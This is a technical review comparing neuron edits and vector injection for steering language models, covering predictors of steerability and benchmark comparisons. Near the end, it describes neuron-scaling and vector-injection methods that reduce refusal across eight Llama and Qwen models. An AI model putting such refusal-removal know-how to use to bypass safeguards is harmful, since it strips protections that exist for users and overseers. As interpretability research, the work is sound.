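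The lengths of two vectors and a coefficient for the model family roughly predict the ceiling, or collapse dose. There is no comparable formula for the trigger, which Liu either measures directly or estimates from the type of behaviour. The trigger is a cosine of about 0.3 for switching language or arithmetic, but about 0.6 for a neuron that makes Qwen3.5-2B declare simple sums "mathematically impossible".

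Two attempts to derive the trigger failed. Liu measured how models responded to pushes too small to flip the behaviour, but in Qwen2.5-3B the neurons known to control it averaged 0.16, compared with 0.13 for random neurons from the same layers. A formula based on how the effect curves as the push gets stronger also did not work across behaviours.

In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) had partial success with a similar problem for SAE features. For each feature, they found the smallest push that raised the model's refusal rate by 10 percentage points. Features whose directions were close to many others needed a smaller push, perhaps because pushing one also partly pushes its neighbours. The rank correlation between closeness and push size reached −0.55 in Gemma-2-9B but was no stronger than −0.27 in Llama-3.1-8B. These correlations are enough to suggest which features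 to try first, but the paper's measures explained almost none of the variation in how large a push a feature needed. It is also unclear whether the pattern holds for neurons.

Liu specified in advance that the law would be refuted by a neuron that gave no coherent control even though its trigger was below its predicted ceiling, or by an output that collapsed far below the ceiling predicted for that model family and depth. Liu concludes that none of the 15 neurons met either condition, but two cases make that conclusion less convincing.

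One neuron in Qwen2.5-3B appeared to flip the behaviour only at 0.67, above the 0.57 at which the output collapsed. Liu later found that the collapse came from pushing the neuron in the opposite direction, which had no effect on the behaviour. With both thresholds measured in the same direction, the behaviour flipped at about 0.40 and the output did not collapse until at least 0.85. The correction is reasonable, but Liu made it only after seeing the result.

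The other case is harder to reconcile with the law. For a neuron in layer 34 of Qwen3-4B, Liu predicted a ceiling of 0.74, but the output collapsed at 0.27, about a quarter of the predicted dose. That looks like the second kind of refutation, but Liu counts it as a window that closed because the neuron was too late in the network. If an unexpected collapse can be reclassified this way, the law is harder to disprove than the stated conditions suggest.

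### Why gradients can miss these neurons

A gradient measures the effect of a very small change, and some neurons have almost no effect until the push is large. As an invented example, suppose the logit gap between Chinese and English is

gap = −10 + 0.04 × t²

At a dose of 0, the gap favours English and its gradient is exactly zero, so ranking neurons by gradient would put this one last. But at a dose of 16, the gap is slightly above zero and the model switches to Chinese.

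Liu argues that this is typical of neurons that control a behaviour, because they act mainly through later layers. Ranking by gradient put the arithmetic neuron last of 61 candidates and the language neuron in the bottom few percent. Ranking by curvature, the t² term in the example, put the arithmetic neuron first among the same 61, but it was no better at finding new switches. In two Qwen models, Liu scanned 200 neurons for curvature related to arithmetic, and even those with the highest curvature did not change the operation.

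Liu also argues that gradients favour neurons with long write directions, and that these neurons collapse the output at small doses. This argument is less persuasive, because the same neurons should also trigger the behaviour at proportionally small doses.

Other work supports the general explanation, but suggests that the problem may be smaller for neurons than for attention heads. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) studied the errors in using gradients to estimate the effect of replacing an activation. They traced most of the error to the nonlinear response of later layers. Correcting for this reduced the error by 72–90% for the most important attention heads, but by only 2–7% for neurons' activations, which Liu changes. Gradients may therefore be fairly accurate for the differences in activation between ordinary prompts, and inaccurate mainly for much larger changes.

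Liu's claim also applies only to gradients taken at the starting activation and for the next token. Such a gradient is unlikely to find the arithmetic neuron, which takes eight tokens to have an effect. Integrated gradients might do better, but Liu did not test them. *Beyond Patching* (2026) explains that they reduce the error when the effect is flat at the starting point.

Searching for neurons that respond strongly to a change of prompt, as Liu does, has the opposite weakness, because many of these neurons control nothing. In *Readable but Not Controllable* (2026), neurons whose activity helped detect false medical answers were not clearly better than random neurons for changing the answers.

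### Removing a neuron and pushing it are different tests

Removing neurons can leave a behaviour intact even when a large enough change to the activation of one of them would alter it. The language neuron shows that Liu and colleagues were therefore too quick to conclude from a failed ablation that editing neurons is unsuited to controlling language choice.

The two edits differ in size, which helps explain this. In the earlier example with a budget of 50, suppose the neuron's normal activation is 1. Ablating the neuron is then a push of −1, or 0.02 budgets, which barely rotates the residual stream. Doubling its activation would also fail, because that is a push of only +1. Switching the behaviour takes a push of about 16, far more than the neuron normally contributes.

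The published experiments don't isolate this difference, however, because they also used different neurons. The 50 language neurons that Liu and colleagues ablated in Qwen3-4B were all in layers 32 to 35, whereas the neuron that switches the language is in layer 25. Ablating and pushing the layer-25 neuron in separate runs on the same prompts would allow a direct comparison.

The single neuron changes the language at layer 25, which also complicates Liu and colleagues' conclusion that the model has committed to a language by layer 24. They injected their language direction into Qwen3-4B at a fixed strength of 50, and it worked best between layers 9 and 22 and not at all from layer 24 onwards. Perhaps that strength was too weak in later layers, where the residual stream has a larger norm and the same vector rotates it less. Or the remaining layers may still respond to the neuron's write direction.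 Injecting both directions at layer 25, with doses that produce the same rotation, would help distinguish these explanations.

A successful push doesn't show that Qwen3-4B normally uses the neuron to choose a language. A low FFN/Skip ratio could therefore still be a good reason not to ablate neurons, but it isn't a reason to rule out pushing one.

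## What predicts whether a steering direction will work?

Liu found no formula that predicts when pushing a neuron will change a behaviour. For difference-of-means vectors, researchers have proposed several measurements to make before steering. These might also help check whether the model represents a behaviour linearly, which is a condition for injection to work under Liu and colleagues' rule.

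Some of the measurements test whether the model's output step can already decode a concept from the residual stream. Others compare the distance between examples with and without a behaviour to the variation among those examples.

### Reading a concept before the last layer

Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, combines three measurements into a Linear Accessibility Profile, which a researcher calculates separately for each layer.

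The main one uses the logit lens, a way to see what a model would predict if it stopped early. It applies the final rescaling and the unembedding matrix to the residual stream at an earlier layer. Billa uses prompts with a known one-token answer, such as "Paris is the capital of", and calculates:

lens accuracy = prompts whose correct token has the highest logit at this layer / all prompts

This requires no training. Gemma-2-2B has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, so guessing would score almost zero.

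A low lens accuracy doesn't mean that the information is missing, because a layer may hold it in a form that later layers convert. Billa therefore trains a small neural network f to adjust the residual stream before applying the lens:

adjusted h = h + f(h)

probe gap = lens accuracy with adjusted h − lens accuracy with h

For geography questions in Gemma-2-2B, lens accuracy was 28% at the best layer, but the network raised it to 100%, a gap of 0.72.

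The last measurement is sensitivity to perturbation. Billa adds a random vector with 1% of the residual stream's length, records how far the logits move, and averages over ten such vectors:

sensitivity = average of (length of the change in the logits / length of the added vector)

At a layer with high sensitivity, later layers amplify even small random pushes, so the effect of a steering vector is hard to predict.

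Billa uses the two accuracies to define three regimes:

- If lens accuracy is low even after the adjustment, the concept is absent at that layer and no steering method can work.
- If only the adjusted accuracy is high, the concept is present but not aligned with the output. A difference-of-means vector should fail, although an SAE feature might work.
- If the ordinary lens accuracy is high, the concept is aligned with the output and a difference-of-means vector should work.

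Adding a vector v to the hidden state h produces roughly the logits from h plus the logits from v, so it promotes a word if v points towards that word's vector in the unembedding matrix. Like the formula for a neuron's direct effect, this approximation leaves out the effect of later layers on v.

### How well does lens accuracy predict steering?

To test the profile, Billa chose one answer as a target and computed a difference-of-means vector from the prompts with that answer and those with other answers. Billa then added the vector to the model's activations on the other prompts and measured how much the target's probability rose.

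The main test used families of questions with two possible answers, such as whether a country is in Europe or Asia. The families were similar in size and consistently worded. Across 24 of them, the rank correlation between a family's highest lens accuracy and its largest steering effect was between 0.86 and 0.91 in five models. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, lens accuracy for continents reached 0.70, and steering raised the target's probability by 77 percentage points.

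Some of the results for Gemma-2-2B show where the measure works and where it doesn't:

| Possible answers | Highest lens accuracy | Largest rise in probability (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Europe or Asia | 0.41 | 19.8 |
| Solid or liquid | 0.21 | 14.6 |
| Plant or animal | 0.49 | 3.8 |
| Even or odd | 0.27 | 0.6 |
| Wet or dry | 0.02 | 0.7 |
| Ancient or modern | 0.00 | 0.0 |

Low lens accuracy reliably predicts that steering will have little effect. Billa advises against steering when the highest lens accuracy is below 0.05, and none of the eight such families with a measured effect gained more than 0.8 points. Accuracy above 0.1, which Billa considers promising, is less informative. Of the 12 families in that range, five gained at least 13 points and five gained less than 4. The correlation between accuracy and gain among these 12 is 0.52, which is not statistically significant.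 The correlation is similar in Pythia-2.8B (0.50 for nine families), but between 0.84 and 0.93 in the other three models.

Measuring success as a rise in probability may also make the correlation look stronger. If steering adds 2 to a word's logit, a probability of 20% rises to 65%, but a probability of 0.1% rises only to 0.7%. A word that the lens never ranks first probably starts with a low probability, so steering would seem to fail even if it moved the word's logit as much as it does for other words. Measuring the change in the logit instead would avoid this.

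The correlation also depended on keeping the families alike. Billa's five other families were arithmetic, geography, sequences such as the days of the week, word changes such as plurals, and analogies. They differ in format and number of possible answers, and across them the correlation was only 0.18 and not significant. Billa argues, plausibly, that these differences hide the underlying relationship. But refusal, language and sycophancy differ at least as much, so the figures of 0.86 to 0.91 are probably too optimistic for someone deciding whether to steer one of them.

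Billa used the same five families to test whether lens accuracy identifies the right layer. Lens accuracy and steering effects both tend to increase with depth, which alone could make them correlate. After controlling for layer number, their correlation across all 130 family-layer combinations in Gemma-2-2B was 0.51. It was positive in every family, though not significant for geography. Neighbouring layers have very similar residual streams, so the 130 observations are far from independent.

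Steering at the layer with the highest lens accuracy, excluding the last layer, achieved at least 99.6% of the best possible effect in every family. However, always steering at the second-to-last layer achieved 79–100%, so most of the benefit came from choosing a late layer. Steering at the middle layer, a common practice, had almost no effect on these tasks. In another test on Gemma-2-2B, adding a vector from London to Paris at layer 13 changed nothing, but adding it at layer 22 made the model continue "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France".

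The evidence for the middle regime is weaker than Billa suggests. Billa writes that adjusted lens accuracy exceeded 0.7 for all five families at layer 15, where ordinary lens accuracy was zero. But in the paper's results, adjusted lens accuracy peaks at 0.65 for word changes and 0.63 for analogies across all layers. So "present but not aligned" can describe the failure of middle-layer steering for at most three of the five families. Billa also did not test whether SAE features work in this regime.

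### Steering towards an answer the lens can't read

Difference-of-means vectors can work even when the logit lens doesn't show the right answer at any layer. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, tested 12 tasks, such as naming a country's capital or forming a plural, in six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each vector was the average difference in activations between prompts with worked examples and prompts without them. Nadaf counted steering as successful if the steered model got more than 10% of answers right without examples, and the lens as successful if its top ten tokens included the right answer more than 10% of the time.

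Steering and the lens both succeeded in 58 of the 72 combinations of task and model. Steering alone succeeded in ten, the lens alone succeeded in three, and both failed in one. The clearest mismatch was naming capitals in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, where injection at layer 4 produced 88% correct answers, while the lens never exceeded 5.6%.

Nadaf then trained a small nonlinear network to find the answer in the ten cases where only steering had worked. It succeeded in five. Billa would classify those five as present but not aligned, which means a difference-of-means vector should have failed. Billa would classify the other five as absent, which means no method should have worked. The absent cases are weaker counterexamples because each task had fewer than 100 different inputs, and a network trained on so little data could easily miss information that is there.

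The two studies probably disagree because their vectors have different purposes. Billa's vectors promote one particular word, such as "Paris", so they need to point towards that word. Nadaf's vectors make the model carry out a task whose answer changes with the prompt. When Nadaf applied the unembedding matrix to these vectors, correct answers made up at most 3.5% of the top 50 tokens on average. The vectors also worked best in early or middle layers, which left many later layers to compute the answer.

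Refusing a request or correcting a false premise is more like carrying out a task than producing one fixed word, so low lens accuracy is a poor reason to give up on steering these behaviours, and Billa's advice to steer in late layers may not apply to them.

For tasks with right answers, a model's ordinary accuracy may predict how well steering works almost as well as lens accuracy does. Nadaf found that a model's accuracy on a task without steering or examples correlated at 0.72 to 0.87 with how well steering worked. Billa found that lens accuracy was much higher on questions the model answered correctly. Before relying on lens accuracy, it would be useful to know whether it predicts steering any better than ordinary accuracy.

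### Why an accurate probe can be a poor guide

Another common approach is to train a linear classifier, or probe, to detect a concept in the residual stream, and steer at the layer where the probe is most accurate. Billa found that this can fail badly. Probes were more than 93% accurate at every layer of Gemma-2-2B, including the first. But for sequences, steering at the layer with the most accurate probe raised the target's probability by only 0.4 percentage points, compared with 35 points at the best layer for steering. With 2,304 dimensions and only a few hundred prompts, a classifier can nearly always find some direction that separates two groups of prompts.

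A probe can also find the wrong direction for steering. Suppose two groups' averages differ by (4, 1), and the standard deviation within each group is 4 on the first axis and 0.2 on the second. The groups are then one standard deviation apart on the first axis and five apart on the second, so the best probe relies almost entirely on the second. But most of the difference between the averages is on the first axis, and steering along the probe's direction would barely change the value on that axis.

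Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a range of directions between these two extremes:

direction = (W + kI)⁻¹ v, scaled to length one

W is a matrix describing how the examples vary within the groups, I is the identity matrix and k is a number the researcher chooses. A small k gives a direction suited to telling the groups apart, and a very large k gives v itself. To make the comparison fair, the researchers set the strength of each push so that all the directions disturbed the model's predictions on neutral text equally.

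For truthfulness and sentiment in three models, the directions that steered best were closer to the difference-of-means vector, v, than the best probe. This held in 59 of 60 combinations of model, concept and layer. For sentiment, a direction between the two extremes worked 27–56% better than v, but this advantage shrank or disappeared when probing and steering used matching texts. A difference-of-means vector is therefore a sensible default, and high probe accuracy alone is weak evidence that steering will work.

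Separation measured along the steering direction can still be informative. Billa measured it this way for refusal in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, because refusal has no single correct token to look for with the logit lens. At the middle layer, the refusal direction separated 40 harmful prompts from 40 harmless ones with 98.8% accuracy, and steering worked. Across eight layers, the correlation between separation and steering effect was 0.945. But both increased with depth, and separation was already 65–88% in the first three layers, where steering had no useful effect. The result supports measuring separation for behaviours like refusal, but it does not test lens accuracy.

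### Comparing the difference with the spread

A large difference between two averages means less if the examples vary widely around them. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, therefore divide the squared length of the difference-of-means vector by the variation within the groups:

signal-to-noise ratio = (length of v)² / (total variance with the behaviour + total variance without it)

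A group's total variance is the sum of its variances on every dimension of the residual stream. Suppose v has length 2, so its squared length is 4. The ratio is 4/2 = 2.0 if the two total variances add up to 2, and 4/20 = 0.2 if they add up to 20. A measure based only on the length of v would be the same in both cases.

They tested the ratio on six models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, using 38 multiple-choice datasets on personality, truthfulness and safety. For each question, they recorded the residual stream after the answer that matched the behaviour and after the one that did not. They used half of each dataset to calculate v and the ratio, and the other half to measure steering. They measured steerability as the slope of the line relating injection strength to the logit of the matching answer minus the logit of the other answer.

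The correlation between the ratio and steerability was 0.76 across all models, datasets and layers, and between 0.69 and 0.82 in individual models. It was 0.74 after controlling for the dataset, so the ratio helps to identify good layers for a given behaviour. It was also 0.74 after controlling for the layer, so the ratio helps to identify which behaviours respond at a given layer. The rank correlation weakened more after controlling for the dataset, to 0.56.

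Part of the relationship between the signal-to-noise ratio and steerability may come from how steering was measured. The experiments injected multiples of the steering vector v without first scaling it to length one, so a longer v gave a larger push at the same nominal strength and probably a steeper slope. A longer v also raises the signal-to-noise ratio. On the personality datasets, the squared length of v alone correlated with steerability at 0.60 to 0.72 in the Qwen and Gemma models, and in Qwen3-4B it predicted steerability better than the full ratio did. Repeating the test with vectors of equal length would show how much of the relationship remains.

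### Does a high ratio mean the vector points the right way?

Bhattarai and Alhanai suggest that the ratio predicts steering because it reflects how closely v matches the true direction of the behaviour. The true direction is unknown in a real model, so they tested this with artificial data. Each example was a sum of many feature directions, and the two groups differed only in how strongly one feature was present. The ratio correlated strongly with how closely v matched the true direction (0.91), weakly with the number of active features (−0.33), and not at all with how much the feature directions overlapped.

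A strong correlation is what basic statistics would predict for data like these. Suppose the true averages are a squared distance G apart, the total variances add up to T, and there are n independent examples in each group. Random error then adds about T/n to the squared length of v, mostly at right angles to the true direction, so:

(cosine between v and the true direction)² ≈ G / (G + T/n)

For a given number of examples, a higher ratio of G to T therefore means a more accurate vector. More examples also improve accuracy and make this ratio matter less. With G = 4 and only four examples per group, the cosine is about 0.94 for T = 2 and 0.67 for T = 20. With 100 examples per group, it is above 0.97 in both cases, even though one ratio is ten times the other. The artificial data were much noisier than this, so v varied in accuracy even with 400 pairs of examples.

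Random error is therefore unlikely to be the main reason steering fails on large datasets. Consistent differences other than the intended one, such as length or format, could be a bigger problem, because adding examples doesn't remove them. The artificial data contained no such differences, so the experiment can't show whether the signal-to-noise ratio would detect a vector that reliably captures the wrong thing. A consistent difference in format could even raise the ratio.

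### Examples that move the wrong way

A vector that works on average can still fail on many individual prompts. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) tested Llama-2-7B-Chat on 36 multiple-choice datasets, each about one behaviour. One behaviour was preferring smaller immediate rewards, such as 10 dollars now over 100 dollars in a week. Braun's master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, covers the same experiments in more detail, so it is not independent evidence.

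On about a third of the questions (3% to 50%, depending on the dataset), injecting the vector made the model *less* likely to choose the answer that matched the behaviour. An average effect can hide these losses because large gains on other prompts outweigh them.

Two measurements helped to predict which datasets would be reliable. One was the discriminability index, d′. To calculate it, the researcher first projects every example onto the line between the two averages, so that each becomes a single number:

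d′ = distance between the two averages on the line / √(average of the two variances on the line)

Datasets with a higher d′ had larger steering effects and fewer examples that moved the wrong way.

Unlike the signal-to-noise ratio, d′ counts only variation along the steering direction. In the earlier case, v has length 2 and the signal-to-noise ratio is 0.2. If each group has a total variance of 10, divided equally among 1,000 dimensions, its variance along any line is 0.01 and its standard deviation is 0.1. d′ is then 2/0.1 = 20, which shows that groups can be almost perfectly separated along the steering direction even when the signal-to-noise ratio is low.

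The other predictor was directional agreement, the average cosine between v and the difference within each pair of examples. Suppose two pairs have the differences (3, 1) and (3, −1). Their average is (3, 0), which is close to both. The differences (1, 3) and (1, −3) are just as long, but they largely cancel, so their average is only (1, 0). Braun found the same contrast in real data, where individual differences were about twice as long as v in the most steerable datasets and more than four times as long in the least steerable.

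Bhattarai and Alhanai found that, in their six models, directional agreement predicted steerability almost as well as the signal-to-noise ratio, so the finding is not limited to Llama-2. However, both studies used multiple-choice questions. Their results are also correlational, so they don't show that making the examples agree more would improve steering.

Braun compared seven ways of writing the prompt pairs used to build a steering vector. Adding instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour made the activation differences agree much more closely from pair to pair, probably because every pair then contained the same contrast in instructions. Yet the resulting vectors steered no better overall. This suggests that agreement can help to compare behaviours when the prompts have the same form, but is a poor way to choose between forms of prompt.

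The similarity between two steering vectors does not reliably predict their effects. Braun used seven kinds of prompt to make vectors from the same data. The cosine similarities between these vectors ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, but the vectors tended to work well or badly on the same datasets. Nadaf tested vectors from one wording of a task on other wordings. After accounting for the task, the cosine similarity between the two wordings' vectors explained at most another 1.1 percentage points of the variation in success.

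None of these measurements identifies the individual prompts on which steering will backfire. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) uses the model's internal state to predict, before the model has finished its answer, whether a steering attempt will succeed.

### A study that found no relationship

By contrast, Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, found that separation did not predict how well steering worked. They steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours by injecting difference-of-means vectors at layer 15. GPT-4.1 scored the replies from 0 to 100 for how strongly they showed the behaviour. The correlation between separation and this score was −0.045. With 50 behaviours, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.32 to 0.24, so chance alone can't explain the difference from the 0.76 that Bhattarai and Alhanai found.

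Bas and Novak don't make clear what they mean by separation. In one place they describe it as the average difference in activation between positive and negative examples, but in their account of the statistics it is the difference in how strongly those examples expressed the behaviour. The measurements they list for each vector are also behaviour scores, not distances in the residual stream.

The published numbers are consistent with separation being measured as a difference in behaviour scores. A regression slope equals the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the two standard deviations. Given the reported correlation and slope of −0.055, scores after steering varied about 1.2 times as much between behaviours as the separation did, as would be natural if both were on the same scale from 0 to 100. If so, the study found that prompts with a stronger contrast in behaviour did not produce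 better vectors, which doesn't contradict the results on signal-to-noise or d′.

If Bas and Novak did measure the difference in activation, the lack of normalisation could explain part of the conflict. Bhattarai and Alhanai tested the squared length of v on its own in the same model, using their personality datasets. Its correlation with steerability was −0.03, compared with 0.70 for the signal-to-noise ratio. This only partly matches Bas and Novak's result, because the *rank* correlation for squared length was still 0.49, whereas Bas and Novak's was −0.12. Bhattarai and Alhanai also combined many layers, and vectors may be much longer in some layers than in others. This would not affect Bas and Novak's result, since they used only one layer.

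Bas and Novak's examples could also make any measure of separation less useful. For each behaviour, they combined five encouraging instructions and five discouraging or neutral ones with 20 questions. As in Braun's experiment, much of the measured difference may reflect the instructions. A small sample also makes v look longer than it should, because random error adds about T/n to its squared length. Consistent with this, the raw difference between the groups became smaller as they added examples, even though steering improved.

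Bas and Novak also measured success differently. They scored whole replies, so the behaviour had to appear in the text. The other studies recorded how far steering changed the logits of two fixed answers, which can detect a shift too small to change what the model writes. Bas and Novak compared separation with the final score rather than the improvement over an unsteered reply, so a model that was already agreeable would score highly for agreeableness even if the vector did nothing.

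The steered replies were also less coherent, scoring an average of 49 out of 100, compared with about 88 when the researchers asked for the behaviour in the prompt. If a vector is strong enough to damage the text, a low behaviour score may mean that the strength was wrong, not the direction. The study therefore doesn't refute the measures that account for spread, but it is a good reason not to assume that multiple-choice results apply to free text. To settle the matter, researchers could calculate signal-to-noise, d′ and raw distance for the same vectors, then score both the logits and the written replies against an unsteered baseline.

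### Which types of behaviour respond?

Bas and Novak found large differences between types of behaviour. The table compares steering with a prompt that asks Llama to show the behaviour.

| Type of behaviour | Score with steering | Score with a prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits, such as extraversion | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misalignment, such as deception or sycophancy | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Familiar roles, such as a pirate or a vegan advocate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
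| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Results for style were mixed. Steering worked for double spacing but often did worse than a prompt for writing in capital letters.

They conclude that steering can strengthen a general tendency but can't supply the knowledge needed to imitate a particular person. This plausibly explains why steering worked better for personality traits than for public figures. But Nadaf's vectors made models name capitals and translate words, so steering can draw on knowledge that a model already has. One fixed vector may instead carry too little detail about a person, or layer 15 may be the wrong place to inject it.

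The ranking of the types is also uncertain. In Bas and Novak's experiment on injection strength, familiar roles and style reached the highest scores at moderate strengths, while personality traits and misalignment peaked lower. That reverses much of the order in the table. Public figures did worst in both analyses, so that result is the most secure.

### Why these measures can't choose between directions and neurons

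All of these measurements use the residual stream after many components have added to it, so they contain no information about how many neurons produced a difference. Suppose that when a behaviour is present, one neuron in the first model adds 2 along some direction, while 1,000 neurons in the second model each add 0.002 along the same direction. The difference-of-means vector is the same in both models, and if the variation is also the same, so are lens accuracy, d′ and the signal-to-noise ratio. But ablating one of these neurons would remove the whole difference in the first model and a thousandth of it in the second.

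A high score is therefore a reason to expect injecting the direction to work, but not to expect editing neurons to work less well. Truthfulness shows that both interventions can suit the same behaviour. Bhattarai and Alhanai found that the ratio predicted its steerability, and Ahmad and colleagues traced more than half of the signal behind a true-or-false verdict to one or two neurons. To find out which intervention works better for a behaviour, researchers have to try both on the same model and prompts.

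## Which works better when both are tried?

Few studies have tried both kinds of intervention on the same model and behaviour, and neither kind wins consistently. Direction-based interventions were slightly better at controlling the output language. Neuron-level interventions were better at making a model carry out simple tasks, and they often did less damage to its other abilities. But the neuron methods in those studies were also tuned more carefully or made a gentler kind of edit.

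### Switching the output language

The most even contest comes from *CLaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark by Gurgurov and colleagues. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 70 open-ended questions in each of 32 languages and tried to steer the answers into each of those languages in turn. A classifier identified the language of every answer, and another model rated its relevance to the question. The score combines the two:

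score = 2 × language success × relevance / (language success + relevance)

The score is the harmonic mean of its two parts, so it is low if either part is low. If every answer is in Korean but relevance is only 20%, the score is 33 out of 100.

The direction was a difference-of-means vector between the target and source languages, injected at one layer. The neurons came from a method called language activation probability entropy (LAPE). It estimates how often a neuron is active in each language, scales those frequencies to add up to 1, and calculates:

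entropy = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + pₙ log pₙ)

Entropy is 0 for a neuron that is active in only one language and highest for one that is equally active in all of them. Gurgurov and colleagues selected neurons with low entropy and used their average activation on target-language text to set the size of the edit. The method worked best when they also zeroed the neurons for other languages. They edited 1% to 5% of the neurons. Even 1% of this model's feed-forward neurons is about 4,600, far more than the 50 that Liu and colleagues usually ablated.

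| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Difference-of-means vector | 84.5 |
| Language neurons | 80.1 |
| Instruction in English | 67.7 |
| Instruction in the target language | 67.3 |
| Direction from a linear probe | 48.6 |
| Difference of means over SAE features | 42.3 |

The vector scored higher in 23 languages and the neurons in 8, with a tie in Indonesian. The two were close in most languages, with a median advantage of 1.3 points for the vector. Seven languages account for more than 90% of the overall gap. Danish contributed the most, with 90.1 for the vector and 53.7 for the neurons. One possible reason is that related languages share neurons, as Gurgurov and colleagues found, so a search for neurons exclusive to Danish may miss some that are needed for Danish. But the Swedish neurons worked well, so this can't be the whole explanation.

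Both interventions did badly in some languages with relatively little training text. In Maltese, the vector scored 15.6 and the neurons 20.8, while a plain instruction in English scored 68.7. The instruction also scored higher than both interventions in Tibetan, Georgian, Kazakh, Slovak and Swahili.

### Two language studies that measure different things

Other researchers have studied neurons and directions for language control separately. In *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons*, Rahmanisa and colleagues also selected neurons with LAPE, then set each one to its maximum or median activation on text in the target language. This shifted three small models from Indonesian towards the target language on about 90% of factual questions, averaged over 14 languages.

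The measure of success is lenient. A question counts as a success if the target-language answer becomes more probable relative to the original-language answer, even if the original is still far more likely. Setting the English neurons in the small Gemma model to zero was meant to switch English off, but it also counted as a shift towards English on every question.

In *Steering the Language Axis*, Srivastav used a direction instead. He applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the main directions in which a set of vectors varies, and chose the one that best separated two languages. Injecting this direction into Qwen3.5-2B switched its written answers from English to Chinese in 90% of cases, compared with 83% for an instruction and 95% for both together.

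The two figures of about 90% are not comparable because one measures a change in relative probability, the other measures written answers, and they come from different models.

The tests of damage also differ. Rahmanisa and colleagues ran reasoning and knowledge tests in several languages. Amplifying the neurons for the language of the test changed average accuracy by −0.8 to +1.3 points, depending on the model and test. Amplifying neurons for a different language lowered it by up to 7.2 points.

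*Steering the Language Axis* reports the cost of making Qwen3.5-2B reason in Chinese about 200 school science questions in English:

| Condition | Replies with Chinese reasoning | Replies with a valid answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0% | 100% | 92.0% |
| Instruction only | 70.5% | 99% | 85.5% |
| Moderate injection | 98% | 87% | 80.5% |
| Strong injection | 100% | 0% | 0% |

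Much of the accuracy loss under moderate injection came from replies without a valid final answer. Accuracy was 92.5% among the 174 replies that had one. The losses of 7.2 points in the neuron study and 11.5 points in the injection study don't show that neuron-level interventions are safer, because the neuron study did not require the model to reason in another language and then finish in a fixed format.

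Even methods with the same name may not be comparable. PCA came last in *CLaS-Bench*, with a score of 15.1. But when Srivastav compared a PCA direction with a difference-of-means vector, changing the residual stream by the same amount with each, PCA won by 24.5% to 11.2% for English to Chinese and 47.5% to 25.2% for the reverse. *CLaS-Bench* applied PCA to text in the target language alone, which mostly reveals how sentences within one language differ, while Srivastav looked for the direction that separates two languages.

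### A few selected neurons against function vectors

Ernst and colleagues found a much larger advantage for individual units. Their method, Distributed Sparse Interventions (DSI), adds a separate amount to each of a few units. These units are part of attention, so the results don't show that feed-forward neurons would do as well.

The study covered 12 tasks, such as naming a country's capital or picking the fruit from a list of three words. The aim was to make a model do the task without worked examples in the prompt. DSI chooses the units in four steps:

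1. It computes each unit's average activation on prompts with ten worked examples, minus its average on prompts without any.
2. It multiplies this difference by a gradient, to estimate how much the change would raise the logit of the correct answer. The gradient uses corrections similar to those in RelP.
3. It keeps the n units with the largest estimated effects, where the researcher chooses n.
4. It repeatedly adjusts the strengths and replaces units, never using more than n, to make the correct answers more probable.

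The last step matters because edits can interact. Suppose an output is the product of two activations, both equal to 3. Raising either one by 1 increases the output from 9 to 12, a gain of 3. Raising both increases it to 16, a gain of 7, while the separate gains add up to only 6. Estimates made one unit at a time leave out the extra 1. In Llama-3.2-3B, some of the 16 units with the highest estimated effects lowered the correct answer's logit.

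For comparison, Ernst and colleagues used function vectors, which combine the average outputs of attention heads that matter across many tasks. They added the vector at one layer, chosen in the version below as the best layer for each task. The answer is in the prompt for "selection" tasks but not for "recall" tasks.

| Model and type of task | Function vector | 64 units, one shared strength | 64 units, full method |
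|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, recall | 57% | 66% | 89% |
| Qwen3-8B, recall | 33% | 53% | 87% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, selection | 63% | 73% | 98% |
| Qwen3-8B, selection | 43% | 65% | 98% |

In Qwen3-8B, 4 to 32 units were enough for most tasks. The function vector reached 97% on its best recall task in that model, about the same as DSI, but 0% on its worst. The full method with 64 units scored at least 70% on every task in both models.

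However, most of this advantage comes from the last step of DSI, which refines the choice of units and their individual strengths. Replacing the vector with 64 units that share one strength gained 9 to 22 points, and the refinement gained another 23 to 34. The function vector had no comparable refinement. A vector trained to make the correct answers more probable would be a fairer comparison and might close much of the gap.

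### Do neuron edits do less damage?

*Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* (Herring, Naviasky and Malhotra, 2026) makes the strongest case that editing neurons preserves a model's other abilities. Its method, contrastive neuron attribution (CNA), records every feed-forward neuron's activation at the last token of prompts from two contrasting sets and averages the difference between the sets. It then selects the 0.1% of neurons with the largest differences, about 459 in Llama-3.1-8B, and excludes any that rank highly on nearly all prompts. The intervention multiplies the selected neurons' activations by a number between 0 and 1.

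One study compared how CNA and contrastive activation addition (CAA) affect refusal in eight Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. CAA is a common way of computing and injecting a difference-of-means vector. Both methods generally reduced refusal, although the study's keyword-based scoring sometimes misclassified broken text as a refusal.

CAA had much worse side effects than CNA. With CNA, average accuracy on 1,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, stayed within one point of its original level at every strength. With CAA at full strength, it fell almost to zero. Guessing would score about 25%, since each question has four options, so the models must have stopped giving usable answers rather than simply lost knowledge. Their text also became very repetitive in six of the eight cases.

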